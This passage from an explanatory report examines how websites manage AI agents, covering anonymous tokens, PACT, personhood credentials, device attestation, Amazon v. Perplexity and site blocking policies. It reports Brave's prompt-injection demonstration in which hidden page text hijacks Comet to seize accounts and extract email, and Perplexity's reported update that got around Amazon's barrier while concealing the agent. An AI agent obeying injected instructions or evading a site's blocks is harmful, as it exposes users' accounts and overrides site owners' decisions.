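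The issuer can't recognise the token later because it signs a disguised version, a method called a *blind signature*. In a toy example, the issuer's public rule is to cube a number and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. With real key sizes, only the issuer can reverse the rule.

The browser picks a random number, 13, for its token. To disguise it, the browser picks another number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 13 by 8 to get 104, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and sends the 5 to the issuer. The issuer runs its rule backwards and returns 14, because 14 cubed also leaves a remainder of 5. The browser divides 14 by 2, which removes the disguise and gives 7.

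The token is the pair 13 and 7. The shop can check it because 7 cubed is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. The issuer has seen only 5 and 14. Even if it compares records with the shop, it can't connect those numbers to this token, because the browser would also have sent 5 if it had picked 10 and disguised it with 8. Real tokens use a random string of 32 bytes and numbers more than 600 digits long.

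The mathematics protects only the token, so a shop may still recognise a visitor by a cookie, an IP address or the time of the visit. A dishonest issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key, so that the key identifies them. Davidson and colleagues list both problems among the ways people could lose their anonymity.

### Limits that a site can adjust

Privacy Pass tokens also have practical drawbacks. Each one works once and takes about half a kilobyte of traffic to issue. A site can't cancel tokens, so if someone receives 100 and misbehaves after using two, the other 98 still work. Cloudflare adds that sites have no way to report that an issuer's tokens often come from abusers, which makes it hard for a new issuer to earn trust.

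Two newer designs deal with some of this. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the browser contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of unlinkable visits. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a hidden balance. The site checks that the balance is high enough, then returns a new credential with the balance raised or lowered, without learning the amount.

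| | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for each one issued | One | Up to a fixed number | One, but the site returns a replacement |
| Several requests at once | Yes, with several tokens | Yes | No |
| Can the site change the allowance later? | No | No | Yes |

These designs suit cloud agents, whose users share addresses and fingerprints. Cloudflare suggests that an AI company could act as attester and allow each customer, say, 100 tokens an hour. A site could then limit each customer separately without giving anyone a lasting identifier. The AI company would have to be honest, but an issuer can stop trusting one that hands out too many tokens.

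As currently designed, both ARC and ACT require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. Cloudflare says that, as a result, only sites behind Cloudflare could accept credentials it issued. Versions that any site could check are possible, but they take more resources.

Neither ARC nor ACT is a finished standard. ARC was a working-group draft by March 2026, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*. ACT was still an individual proposal when Schlesinger and Meunier revised it in February 2026 in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*.

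### What the browser makers propose

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft, whose browsers make up about 79% of the traffic in Cloudflare's figures. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, also helped develop the technology, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Apple isn't among the named partners.

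In Mozilla's version of the design, any website that has a relationship with a user can vouch for them as an "Anchor". The relationship has to involve something an attacker can't cheaply get thousands of, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

For example, a VPN company could act as an Anchor and give each subscriber's browser a few tokens, called Endorsements. When a subscriber visits a pet shop's website, the browser exchanges one for a Credential from the shop's Moderator, the party that sets the shop's limits. The shop can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites. The Moderator learns that the Endorsement came from an Anchor it trusts, but not which one, so it can't tell that the visitor uses a VPN. Afterwards, it can raise or lower the Credential's allowance without tracking the visitor.

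Mozilla wants the shop to learn only whether the visitor is within the shop's rate limit. Bernama's *Cloudflare Collaborates With Leading Browsers to Develop a Privacy-First Protocol* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Cloudflare, that the protocol will help people and bots prove that their traffic is "not malicious". Staying within a rate limit doesn't prove this, because a thief who pays once with a stolen card would also be within the limit.

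An agent could carry its user's Credentials, and the user would be held responsible for what it does. Or the agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its agents. Sites that don't want agents could refuse that Anchor, but they couldn't use PACT to detect an agent that carries its user's Credentials. The token also doesn't record what the user allowed. And if a malicious page hijacks the agent, the user could lose access to every site that shares the Moderator, even after regaining control of the agent.

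Hiding the Anchor also makes PACT harder for sites to use. A Moderator can't give subscribers of a trusted service a larger starting allowance, because that would reveal which service vouched for them. Mozilla concludes that everyone must start with the allowance that suits the weakest Anchor. If one Anchor is a free email service whose accounts are cheap to buy in bulk, the site would have to give every newcomer a very small allowance.

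It is also hard to notice when an Anchor vouches for abusers. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which would be combined into a quality score for each Anchor without exposing any individual. Mozilla admits that without this information, sites would probably trust only a few Anchors that seem safe, and those could become new gatekeepers.

PACT predates the June announcement but is still at an early stage. Trouton (2025), who works at Google, proposed it to a W3C group on fraud in December, and Schlesinger (2026) invited the group to a workshop on PACT's open questions in May. At the end of July, Search Engine Journal still described it as "only a proposal". Mozilla says the design needs a rigorous analysis of its privacy and security.

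### Proof that a person exists

A paid subscription doesn't prove that its holder is a person, since one person or company can buy many. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter check. An issuer, such as a government or another trusted institution, would verify that each applicant is a real person and give them at most one credential. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym on each site. If a site banned a pseudonym, the same person couldn't get another one there.

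In 2024, AI could neither pass for a person face to face nor break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. These limits are a better foundation than a puzzle because the check can take place offline.

Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use these credentials to vouch for their AI agents. A site would then learn that an agent belongs to a real person, and could tell when 10,000 agents belong to the same person. It wouldn't learn whether the person is watching, which company runs the agent or what the person allowed it to do. The dental-chew purchase would still need a spending limit and a signed permission.

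People could also rent out their personhood credentials, much as workers at solver services sell CAPTCHA answers. Unlike those workers, who risk nothing, someone who rents out a credential could be banned for life from a site they use. That risk should raise the rental price, though perhaps not by much for sites the owner never visits.

A lifetime ban also makes mistakes much more serious. A customer whose agent was hijacked would need a way to appeal. And if governments were the only issuers, people without identity papers would be shut out of any site that required a credential. Adler and colleagues discuss unequal access, threats to free expression and the power of issuers as risks designers would have to deal with.

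### Approved devices

*Device attestation* is a signed statement from a device or its maker about the device's hardware or software. Manufacturers like it because a phone is expensive to copy and the check needs no effort from the user. It also gives them some control over who can use the web.

Google's 2023 Web Environment Integrity proposal would have let a site ask for a statement about the visitor's device, operating system and browser. Mozilla objected that users would lose control, because the company making the statement would decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and the site would decide which browsers were. If sites had accepted only approved browsers, hardly anyone could have launched a new one.

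The proposal met strong public opposition. The September minutes from W3C (2023) record that the proposal's backers were "stopping exploration" of it for the web. They also describe the underlying problem, which is that any rate limit depends on something scarce, and that scarce thing can become a barrier.

Apple's tokens also depend on device attestation, though they reveal much less to the site. Mozilla says opening Apple's system to other sources of scarcity would weaken its privacy, because the design assumes that the party checking the device and the token's issuer won't combine their records. If many sites required the tokens, access to the web would depend on buying hardware from a few companies.

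Attestation is also a poor way to tell people from agents. An agent running in its user's browser on an approved laptop would pass, while a person using a home-built browser or a ten-year-old computer might fail.

Cloudflare proposes testing any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, run any operating system, and still use the web. It writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers became the only workable signal. This is a good test, but nobody is responsible for applying it.

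### When an optional token becomes compulsory

PACT's designers want to avoid device attestation, but a critic at rud.is (2026) expects them to end up using it. Because tokens are valuable and transferable, people will collect them in bulk to sell. To stop this, issuers would have to limit how many tokens each client gets, which requires a way to recognise the client, and a chip in the device is the obvious choice.

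Mozilla would reply that phone numbers and subscriptions are scarce too. The text-message check Google added to Gmail partly supports this, but attackers can buy phone numbers and subscriptions if a token earns more than they cost. Issuers would then face pressure to ask for stronger proof.

The same critic describes a "ratchet effect", in which a token that starts as a convenience becomes a requirement without anyone deciding it should. An invented example shows how this could happen. A site gets 1,000 honest visits and 100 abusive ones, and none of the abusive visits has a token. If 10% of the honest visits have tokens, 900 don't, and abuse makes up 10% of all visits without tokens. If 95% of the honest visits have tokens, only 50 don't, and abuse makes up two thirds of all visits without tokens. The site now has a good reason to block visits without tokens, even though the people making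 the 50 honest ones haven't changed their behavior.

The critic expects those left behind to include Tor users, security researchers, people who use RSS readers, and archives such as the Internet Archive. Mozilla says that visitors without an Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA, creating an account or logging in, so they would be no worse off than today. But bots can now solve many CAPTCHAs, so a site that kept that option would let bots in too. Over time, the site would probably accept only account creation or a login, which reveal more about the visitor.

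The critic goes too far in calling PACT's power structure identical to Web Environment Integrity's. In Mozilla's design, any site can apply to vouch for its users, and users don't need anyone to approve their software. But this openness isn't guaranteed, because according to rud.is, Cloudflare's announcement favours issuers with "strong knowledge of personhood", which describes a bank or a large account provider much better than a small forum.

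### Lists of approved agents

Agents already face a version of this problem. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts the signing standard but objects to how Cloudflare uses it. To get signed-agent status, a developer has to meet Cloudflare's policy, apply, and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents from its list when their traffic drops off and adds them back when it returns.

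A minimum traffic requirement makes it hard for a new agent to get on the list, because sites may block the agent until it is listed. An agent that one person builds for their own shopping may never qualify. Cloudflare also runs its own platform for agents, so it has a commercial interest in which agents are listed.

Agent Community concedes that the vetting is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers. Without it, a site would have to judge thousands of unfamiliar domains by itself. The complaint is about having only one widely used list. Several independent lists, with published criteria and a way to appeal, would give sites the same help and let a rejected developer apply to another list.

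### The case for building it anyway

Cloudflare replies to these objections that "gates already exist." Sites block shared addresses, demand logins, and judge visitors by fingerprints that most people don't know they have. If nobody builds a private alternative, Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing anything.

Explicit proofs have an advantage over hidden scores. A browser can show its user what a site is asking for and refuse excessive requests. A visitor who lacks a token at least knows what is missing, while someone with a low reCAPTCHA score may never find out why a page didn't work.

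This argument is strongest if tokens replace fingerprints, and PACT can't ensure that. A site could ask for a token and still collect fingerprints for fraud checks or advertising. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* points out that browsers are already restricting fingerprinting, which would make it harder for sites to do both. Mozilla has restricted fingerprinting more than Google, whose browser has by far the largest market share and whose main business is advertising.

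The critic at rud.is would accept a version of PACT with many independent issuers, an appeals process, and exceptions for research, archives and accessibility tools. The critic would also require sites to promise never to treat visitors worse for arriving without a token. That promise would keep optional tokens from gradually becoming mandatory, but it would be very hard to enforce, because sites keep their scoring secret and visitors can't tell whether a low score is due to a missing token.

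## What does the law let a site forbid?

An American site can forbid AI agents in its terms of service and try to block them, but federal hacking law may not help it against the company that makes an agent. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that when Perplexity's assistant shops on Amazon from a customer's own computer, the customer, not Perplexity, is accessing Amazon. The judges kept the ruling narrow, and a court might well decide differently about an agent that runs in the cloud.

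### Access and authorization

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1986. Breaking it can be a crime, and a company that loses money can also sue. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information from it. The loss must come to at least $5,000 within a year. Nearly every website's server counts as a protected computer, because the term includes computers used in interstate commerce.

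Three earlier cases shaped what "access" and "without authorization" mean. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), people had given their Facebook logins to a service that combined their social media accounts. The service kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that this broke the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a site can withdraw a third party's permission even when its users have shared their passwords willingly.

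The Supreme Court read the law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a person who is allowed to use a computer breaks the CFAA by taking information from parts that are off limits, such as a restricted folder, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The justices also described "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

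In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data isn't access without authorization. But LinkedIn eventually won under its user agreement. A lower court found that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

None of these cases settles whether a site can legally forbid an agent from shopping for a customer. An Amazon account requires a password, so *hiQ* doesn't apply. The customer is allowed to use the account, but under *Power Ventures* the customer's permission doesn't protect a third party that Amazon has told to stay out.

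### How the case began

Before Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products couldn't use the Amazon store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued in early November under the CFAA and a similar California law.

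Much of the dispute was about disclosure. Comet gave the same browser name as Google Chrome, and Perplexity chose not to signal when the assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon wanted this signal partly so it could block the assistant, which explains why Perplexity didn't send it.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case, against Perplexity. Chesney wrote that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). This applies the reasoning of *Power Ventures* to an agent. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected.

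The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction on 16 March, a day before it was due to take effect, and Ballard Spahr (2026) confirms that it stayed suspended during the appeal.

### What Amazon and its opponents argued

Amazon's best argument is that it can't protect customers' accounts if it doesn't know when software is operating them. In its complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon says that criminals could hijack Comet's assistant and steal customers' data. A demonstration by the browser company Brave, which Educated Guesswork also describes, shows that this is plausible. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from their Gmail.

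In its October letter, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports that Amazon's complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick". The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

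Educated Guesswork replies that all browsers have security flaws, and that Amazon doesn't sue other browser makers over theirs. It also defends Comet's use of Chrome's name, since browsers have long imitated one another so that sites work properly. But compatibility isn't a reason to hide that the assistant is active, especially after Amazon asked Perplexity to disclose it.

Amazon also complained that Comet spoils the shopping experience the company has spent decades developing. This complaint is weaker, because customers who send Comet to Amazon have chosen to shop that way.

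Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, gave the technical explanation that the judges later adopted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns for digital rights and advises programmers on legal risk. After the ruling, it wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA against people whose tools simply let others use websites in new ways.

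The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute were concerned instead about journalism and research. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) also supported Perplexity, and the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* summarises the institute's warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage such work. Journalists and researchers sometimes study a platform with tools that collect information through volunteers' own accounts. If the platform could make operating such a tool a hacking offence by sending its maker a letter, it could shut down research into its own conduct. This argument holds even if Comet is as insecure as Amazon believes.

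### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

Three judges heard the appeal in June 2026. One expressed concern about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*. On 4 August, the panel cancelled the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

The judges first asked whether Perplexity's computers communicate directly with Amazon's. Suppose a customer asks Comet to find dental chews on Amazon. The browser on the customer's laptop requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with the next step, such as a button to press. The assistant presses the button, and the laptop's browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. On the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon.

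The judges next considered whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers by using the assistant as its tool. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

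The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, which tells courts to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in this civil case because the same words define the crime. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that a ruling for Amazon might expose Comet's users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

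*Power Ventures* didn't change the result. The court in that case spent most of its analysis on authorization and largely assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. The company's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

The ruling depends on the judges' view that the customer is the one using the assistant, even though Perplexity's servers choose most of the clicks. Calling the assistant a tool doesn't settle who is using it, because companies use tools too, and the CFAA covers companies as well as individuals. The judges' view is a reasonable reading of a law about breaking into computers, since the customer picks the site, signs in and asks for the purchase, but it isn't the only reasonable one.

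The reasoning is less convincing for the California law, which also covers someone who *causes* a computer to be accessed. The judges held that the customer does this too. A customer who types "buy dental chews" certainly causes the visit, but Perplexity's instructions cause most of the page requests that follow, and it isn't obvious that only one party can be the cause.

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. The judges found its evidence weak, both on security and on the chance that the assistant would pick a worse product or price. SCC Online reports that the judges thought customers would blame the assistant for a bad choice, because the customers had chosen to use it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit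 development of a nascent technology".

### What the court left open

The judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, as applied to Perplexity's assistant on Amazon's site and on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers wrongful harm outside a contract.

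The ruling is also provisional. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, and they sent the case back to the lower court. No other federal appeals court had ruled on AI agents and the CFAA, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow this ruling.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition. The court refused on 10 September.

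On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is only an allegation, but if Amazon could prove that those servers contact its store directly, the judges' first step would no longer hold.

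### If the browser runs in the cloud

When a cloud agent such as ChatGPT Agent searches Amazon, a machine controlled by the agent's operator requests the page. The operator therefore can't use Perplexity's main defence, and Cooley warns that a court could find that the operator itself had accessed the site.

That finding alone wouldn't make the operator liable, because Amazon would still have to prove the access was unauthorized. The earlier cases suggest the result would depend on the page and on what the site had told the operator. The last column of the table is an inference from those cases, since none of the courts ruled on a cloud agent.

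| Where the agent runs | What it opens | Closest case | Operator's risk under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's computer | The user's account | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Low, within the Ninth Circuit |
| Operator's cloud | A public product page | *hiQ* | Probably low |
| Operator's cloud | The user's account, after the site has told the operator to stop | *Power Ventures* | High |

A cloud operator would have a reply even in the last case. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, compares it to a copyright dispute involving Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded television programmes on equipment it ran. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same logic, a customer who sends a cloud agent to Amazon might be the one accessing Amazon, wherever the browser runs. But Cablevision's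 was a copyright case, and *Power Ventures* is much closer to these facts.

More autonomy could also change the result. The judges noted that Comet's assistant depends on the user's direction. Suppose a customer tells an agent in January to buy chews whenever the price falls below $15, and the agent places an order in June while they're asleep. The customer asked for the order, but it is harder to say they were using a tool to enter Amazon at that moment.

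The distinction between local and cloud agents is awkward for sites, because local agents are the hardest to recognise and now have the best legal protection. Cloud operators, which can identify their agents more easily, take on more legal risk. Wilson Sonsini already advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. If operators follow that advice, sites will have more trouble detecting agents.

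### What sites can still use

In a footnote, the judges said their ruling doesn't prevent Amazon from using its terms of service to control what its customers do on the site. Amazon's Conditions of Use already require agents to identify themselves.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accept its terms when they open an account, but an AI company can argue that it never did. LinkedIn could enforce its user agreement against hiQ, but Amazon may find it harder to show that Perplexity broke a contract when Perplexity's servers don't connect to Amazon's site. Amazon's simplest contract claims are against its own customers, but it has good reason not to sue them.

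A site can also try to hold the AI company responsible for its customers' breach. It could claim tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting somebody else's contract or business relationship, or trespass to chattels, which covers interference with property such as a server. Wilson Sonsini lists both among the questions the judges avoided, along with the federal ban on getting around digital locks on copyrighted material. None of these claims is certain to succeed against an agent that loads a few pages and pays for what it buys.

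Goldman points to a precedent that helps sites. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software that brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks. He suggests that courts may now look more closely at how much an AI company does to help its users. A company that keeps updating its agent to defeat a site's barriers, as Amazon says Perplexity did, looks more like RMG than one that only supplies a browser.

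Sites can also keep blocking agents. The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't broken hacking law, but not that Amazon must let Comet in. In September Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and cited its Conditions of Use. But if an operator's agent runs on the user's own machine and gets past a block, a site in the Ninth Circuit probably can't use the CFAA to stop it. Ropes & Gray recommends that businesses strengthen both their terms and their bot detection. That is sensible, but sites would still have to recognise an agent that looks like its user.

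### What this means for users

If it is the user who accesses Amazon, the user may also be legally responsible for that access. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Comet's users, a question the court didn't answer. But the court thought Congress probably didn't intend to expose people to prosecution for using Comet.

A claim against an ordinary shopper would probably fail. The shopper has a password and Amazon's permission to use the account, and one person buying dental chews won't cause $5,000 of loss. *Van Buren* also makes it hard to treat breaking a rule about how to use a permitted account as hacking. But that case was about why someone used information, and the Ninth Circuit hasn't decided whether sending a forbidden agent into the account is different.

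A more realistic risk is that a site closes the user's account. A user who has broken the site's terms may have little basis to object, and may also lose stored purchases or subscriptions. They may not even know that the terms forbid agents. Goldman worries that if sites put more of these rules in their contracts, people could get into legal trouble through ordinary browsing unless they checked the terms of every site they visit. But Goldman also sees Amazon's side. Amazon said very clearly that it didn't want Comet in its store, and it is fair to ask why the law shouldn't support that.

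Users could also be left with the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a malicious page hijacks the assistant and makes it order a $400 television. The customer could ask Amazon or their bank for a refund, but Amazon's records would show a normal order from the customer's own laptop. The customer could also seek the money from Perplexity, but if Amazon's letter describes Perplexity's terms correctly, Perplexity has disclaimed at least some of the responsibility. The Ninth Circuit left open whether such a disclaimer would hold up, along with other tort and contract questions. Until a court decides, operators have less legal reason to pay for better protection, even though they are the ones who can change how the assistant works.

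## Do sites now treat agents as adversaries, allies or authenticated principals?

Sites now treat agents in all three ways. Amazon, eBay and JPMorgan Chase refuse customers' agents, while Walmart and Shopify have built ways for agents to access their sites. A few companies, including Turkish Airlines and the financial company Mercury, let an agent do specific things on its user's behalf. Many of these policies were weeks old in early December 2026, and commercial interests explain them at least as well as security does.

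### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in early September 2026. Muse shops for users from Meta's cloud computers. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the agent, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that on 20 September, Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon began to get a pop-up instead.

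*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (The News International, 2026) quotes the pop-up, in which Amazon told users that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use and that its customers had agreed to those conditions. Amazon thus relied on its contract with the customer, not on any agreement with Meta.

Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture customers' passwords. It also complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), an Amazon spokesman said such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part.

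Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment details, because Meta keeps them in separate secure storage. Amazon's account and Meta's could both be true, although TechSpot thinks they partly conflict. Meta's systems can hold a customer's Amazon password without showing it to the AI model. This separation helps if a malicious page hijacks the model, but it doesn't answer Amazon's objection, because another company would still be storing Amazon customers' passwords.

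Meta responded to the block by arguing that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it, according to Neely's (2026) summary in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. That is fair, but the customer can still shop on Amazon without an agent, and Amazon seems to expect that most will.

Amazon couldn't have kept Muse out with robots.txt, because Muse could ignore the file and in September didn't give a name that a rule could match. Amazon must have recognised Muse some other way, perhaps by the network addresses of Meta's cloud. It did use robots.txt against OpenAI in November 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI's ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). It added rules for two OpenAI programs, one that fetches pages ChatGPT's users ask about and one that supports OpenAI's search engine.

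Users have reported that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the company Instinct had the same problem as Muse and couldn't use Amazon.

### Deliberate and accidental blocks

eBay changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents" explicitly, as Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, describes. By October other industries had followed. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, reports that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets and that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts and give security as the reason.

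These are all deliberate policies, but other blocks are harder to classify. Some users said Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents. The cause could be an unannounced policy change or a side effect of bot detection.

At Walmart, the blocking looks accidental. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from 6 October, reports that requests to prove the visitor is human stopped agents even at Walmart, which was already a partner of Meta's. Walmart had no reason to want this, and its bot detection was working as it always had.

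None of these reports gives a success rate for agents on partner sites, so it is hard to say how much a partnership helps. Browser agents achieved 79% on common shopping tasks in Time Under Tension's tests, but that figure dates from 2025, before Amazon blocked Muse and before most of the refusals reported in October. The tests in *Back to Basics* are more recent, but the researchers dropped the sites that blocked their agent most often.

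### What publishers can block

Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, but this does little against AI browsers. In October 2025, CJR asked two such browsers, Atlas and Comet, for the full text of a subscriber-only, 9,000-word article in MIT Technology Review, and both supplied it. When CJR asked the same companies' ordinary chatbots, both replied that MIT Technology Review had blocked their crawlers.

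The AI browsers looked like Chrome to the magazine's site. The site sends the whole article to every visitor and then covers it with a request to subscribe or log in, so an agent can read the text underneath. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg send the full text only after a reader logs in. This keeps out agents whose users have no subscription, but an agent with a subscriber's login can still read everything.

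Cloudflare now lets publishers block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements, according to Rijo. This protects the pages where an agent's visit costs the publisher money, but it works only against agents that Cloudflare can recognise.

Keeping an agent out can also send readers elsewhere. Atlas seemed to avoid publishers that were suing OpenAI. When CJR asked it to summarise a New York Times article, it instead drew on coverage from four other news organisations, three of which had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

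### Routes built for agents

Walmart has chosen to work with agents. In October it launched Agent Gateway, which connects outside assistants to its online store, and in November it opened its Black Friday offers to Meta's Muse agent. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says that Muse can search for and compare products but can't see a customer's Walmart shopping history. Walmart gets the order without sharing information that helps it sell the customer other products.

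Meta has similar partnerships with Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others. It brought Muse to the UK in late November with eight retail partners there, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer, and Sainsbury's. Users have to authorise each purchase, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026).

Shopify has become more open to AI agents over the year. In February, Rinehart wrote that Shopify required a person to review any purchase by a buy-for-me agent and steered developers towards its own checkout technology. By October, Shopify had opened its network of shops to agents.

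Some of these purchases no longer involve an agent clicking through a shop's pages. The Information reports that when OpenAI and Google released browser agents in 2025, many developers expected them to shop as people do. Many sites blocked the agents, and those that got in struggled to shop accurately. OpenAI then worked on a checkout inside ChatGPT that exchanges product and order data directly with shops.

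Companies have since written several competing standards for this. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from poppy.md, an independent site that tracks them, lists OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol for paying inside an AI assistant. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, covers finding a product, buying it and handling anything that follows the sale. A shop that supports one of these standards depends on an AI company to keep using it, as Walmart found when OpenAI changed its plans for Instant Checkout.

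A site can also keep its web pages and add functions for agents to them. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, describe a method called WebMCP. Without it, an agent that wants to put dental chews in a basket has to read the page's code, guess which button adds the product, click it and hope that the page hasn't changed in the meantime. With WebMCP, the same step works like this:

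1. The shop's page registers a function called, for example, "add-to-basket". It includes a short description and a list of the information the function needs, such as a product number and a quantity.
2. The browser makes the description available to the agent.
3. The agent calls the function with the number for the chews and a quantity of one.
4. The shop's own code puts the bag in the basket and returns a message confirming it.

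The function runs inside the page, so it uses the customer's existing login and basket.

The shop benefits because agents that use its functions are less likely to press the wrong button, and a page redesign won't confuse them. The shop chooses which functions to offer and can reject a quantity of 500. It also gets a record of which functions agents use, whereas an agent's clicks on an ordinary page can look like a person's. Functions may improve security too, because an altered product photo can't mislead an agent that receives only a price. But if a function returns a seller's written description, that text could still contain a malicious instruction.

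WebMCP doesn't limit what the agent may do or prove who runs it. When the agent calls the shop's functions, it has whatever authority the customer's login gives it, and it can usually still click on the page itself. The shop also loses some of the value of its advertising, because an agent that calls a function doesn't look at the ads around the button.

### Rights for an agent with its user's permission

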